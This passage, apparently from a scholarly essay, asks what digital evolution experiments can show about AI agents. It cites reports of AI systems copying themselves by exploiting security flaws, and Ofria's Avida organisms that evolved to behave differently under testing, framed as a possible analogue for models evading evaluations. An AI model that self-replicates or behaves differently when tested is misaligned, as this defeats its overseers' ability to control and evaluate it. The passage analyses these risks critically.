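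In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. The reports are relevant to whether AI agents can reproduce without human help, but they don't show which traits would spread if the agents did.

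### Three questions before citing a result

Anyone who cites a digital evolution result as evidence about AI agents should be able to answer three questions:

1. Which rule produced the result?
2. Does the deployed system have that rule, or one that works the same way?
3. Did the result persist when researchers changed the rule or the platform?

One warning, which also appears in the HUN-REN summary, is that imperfect control over reproduction will favor systems that escape it. The closest result in digital evolution comes from Ofria's attempt to remove mutants that replicated too fast, after which organisms evolved to behave differently in the test environment. This happened because the test determined which mutants survived but did not fully match the conditions in which they lived. AI developers create a partly similar situation if they test models under artificial conditions and release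 only those that pass. But Ofria's organisms reproduced and mutated many times under the test, whereas a developer may choose among only a few versions.

On the third question, the evasion persisted after one change to the test but not after another, and nobody has repeated the experiment outside Avida. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce organisms that evade a test, but not how often this would happen among AI agents.

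Survival of the flattest has stronger support, because researchers have also found it outside Avida. It requires frequent heritable errors, and copying a model's weights almost never introduces any. Prompts fit better when a language model rewrites them for every new agent. If the effect carries over, heavier rewriting should favor prompts that still work after being reworded, even if other prompts earn more when copied exactly. Researchers could test this in Pilgrim and colleagues' market by varying how much of each prompt the language model may change.
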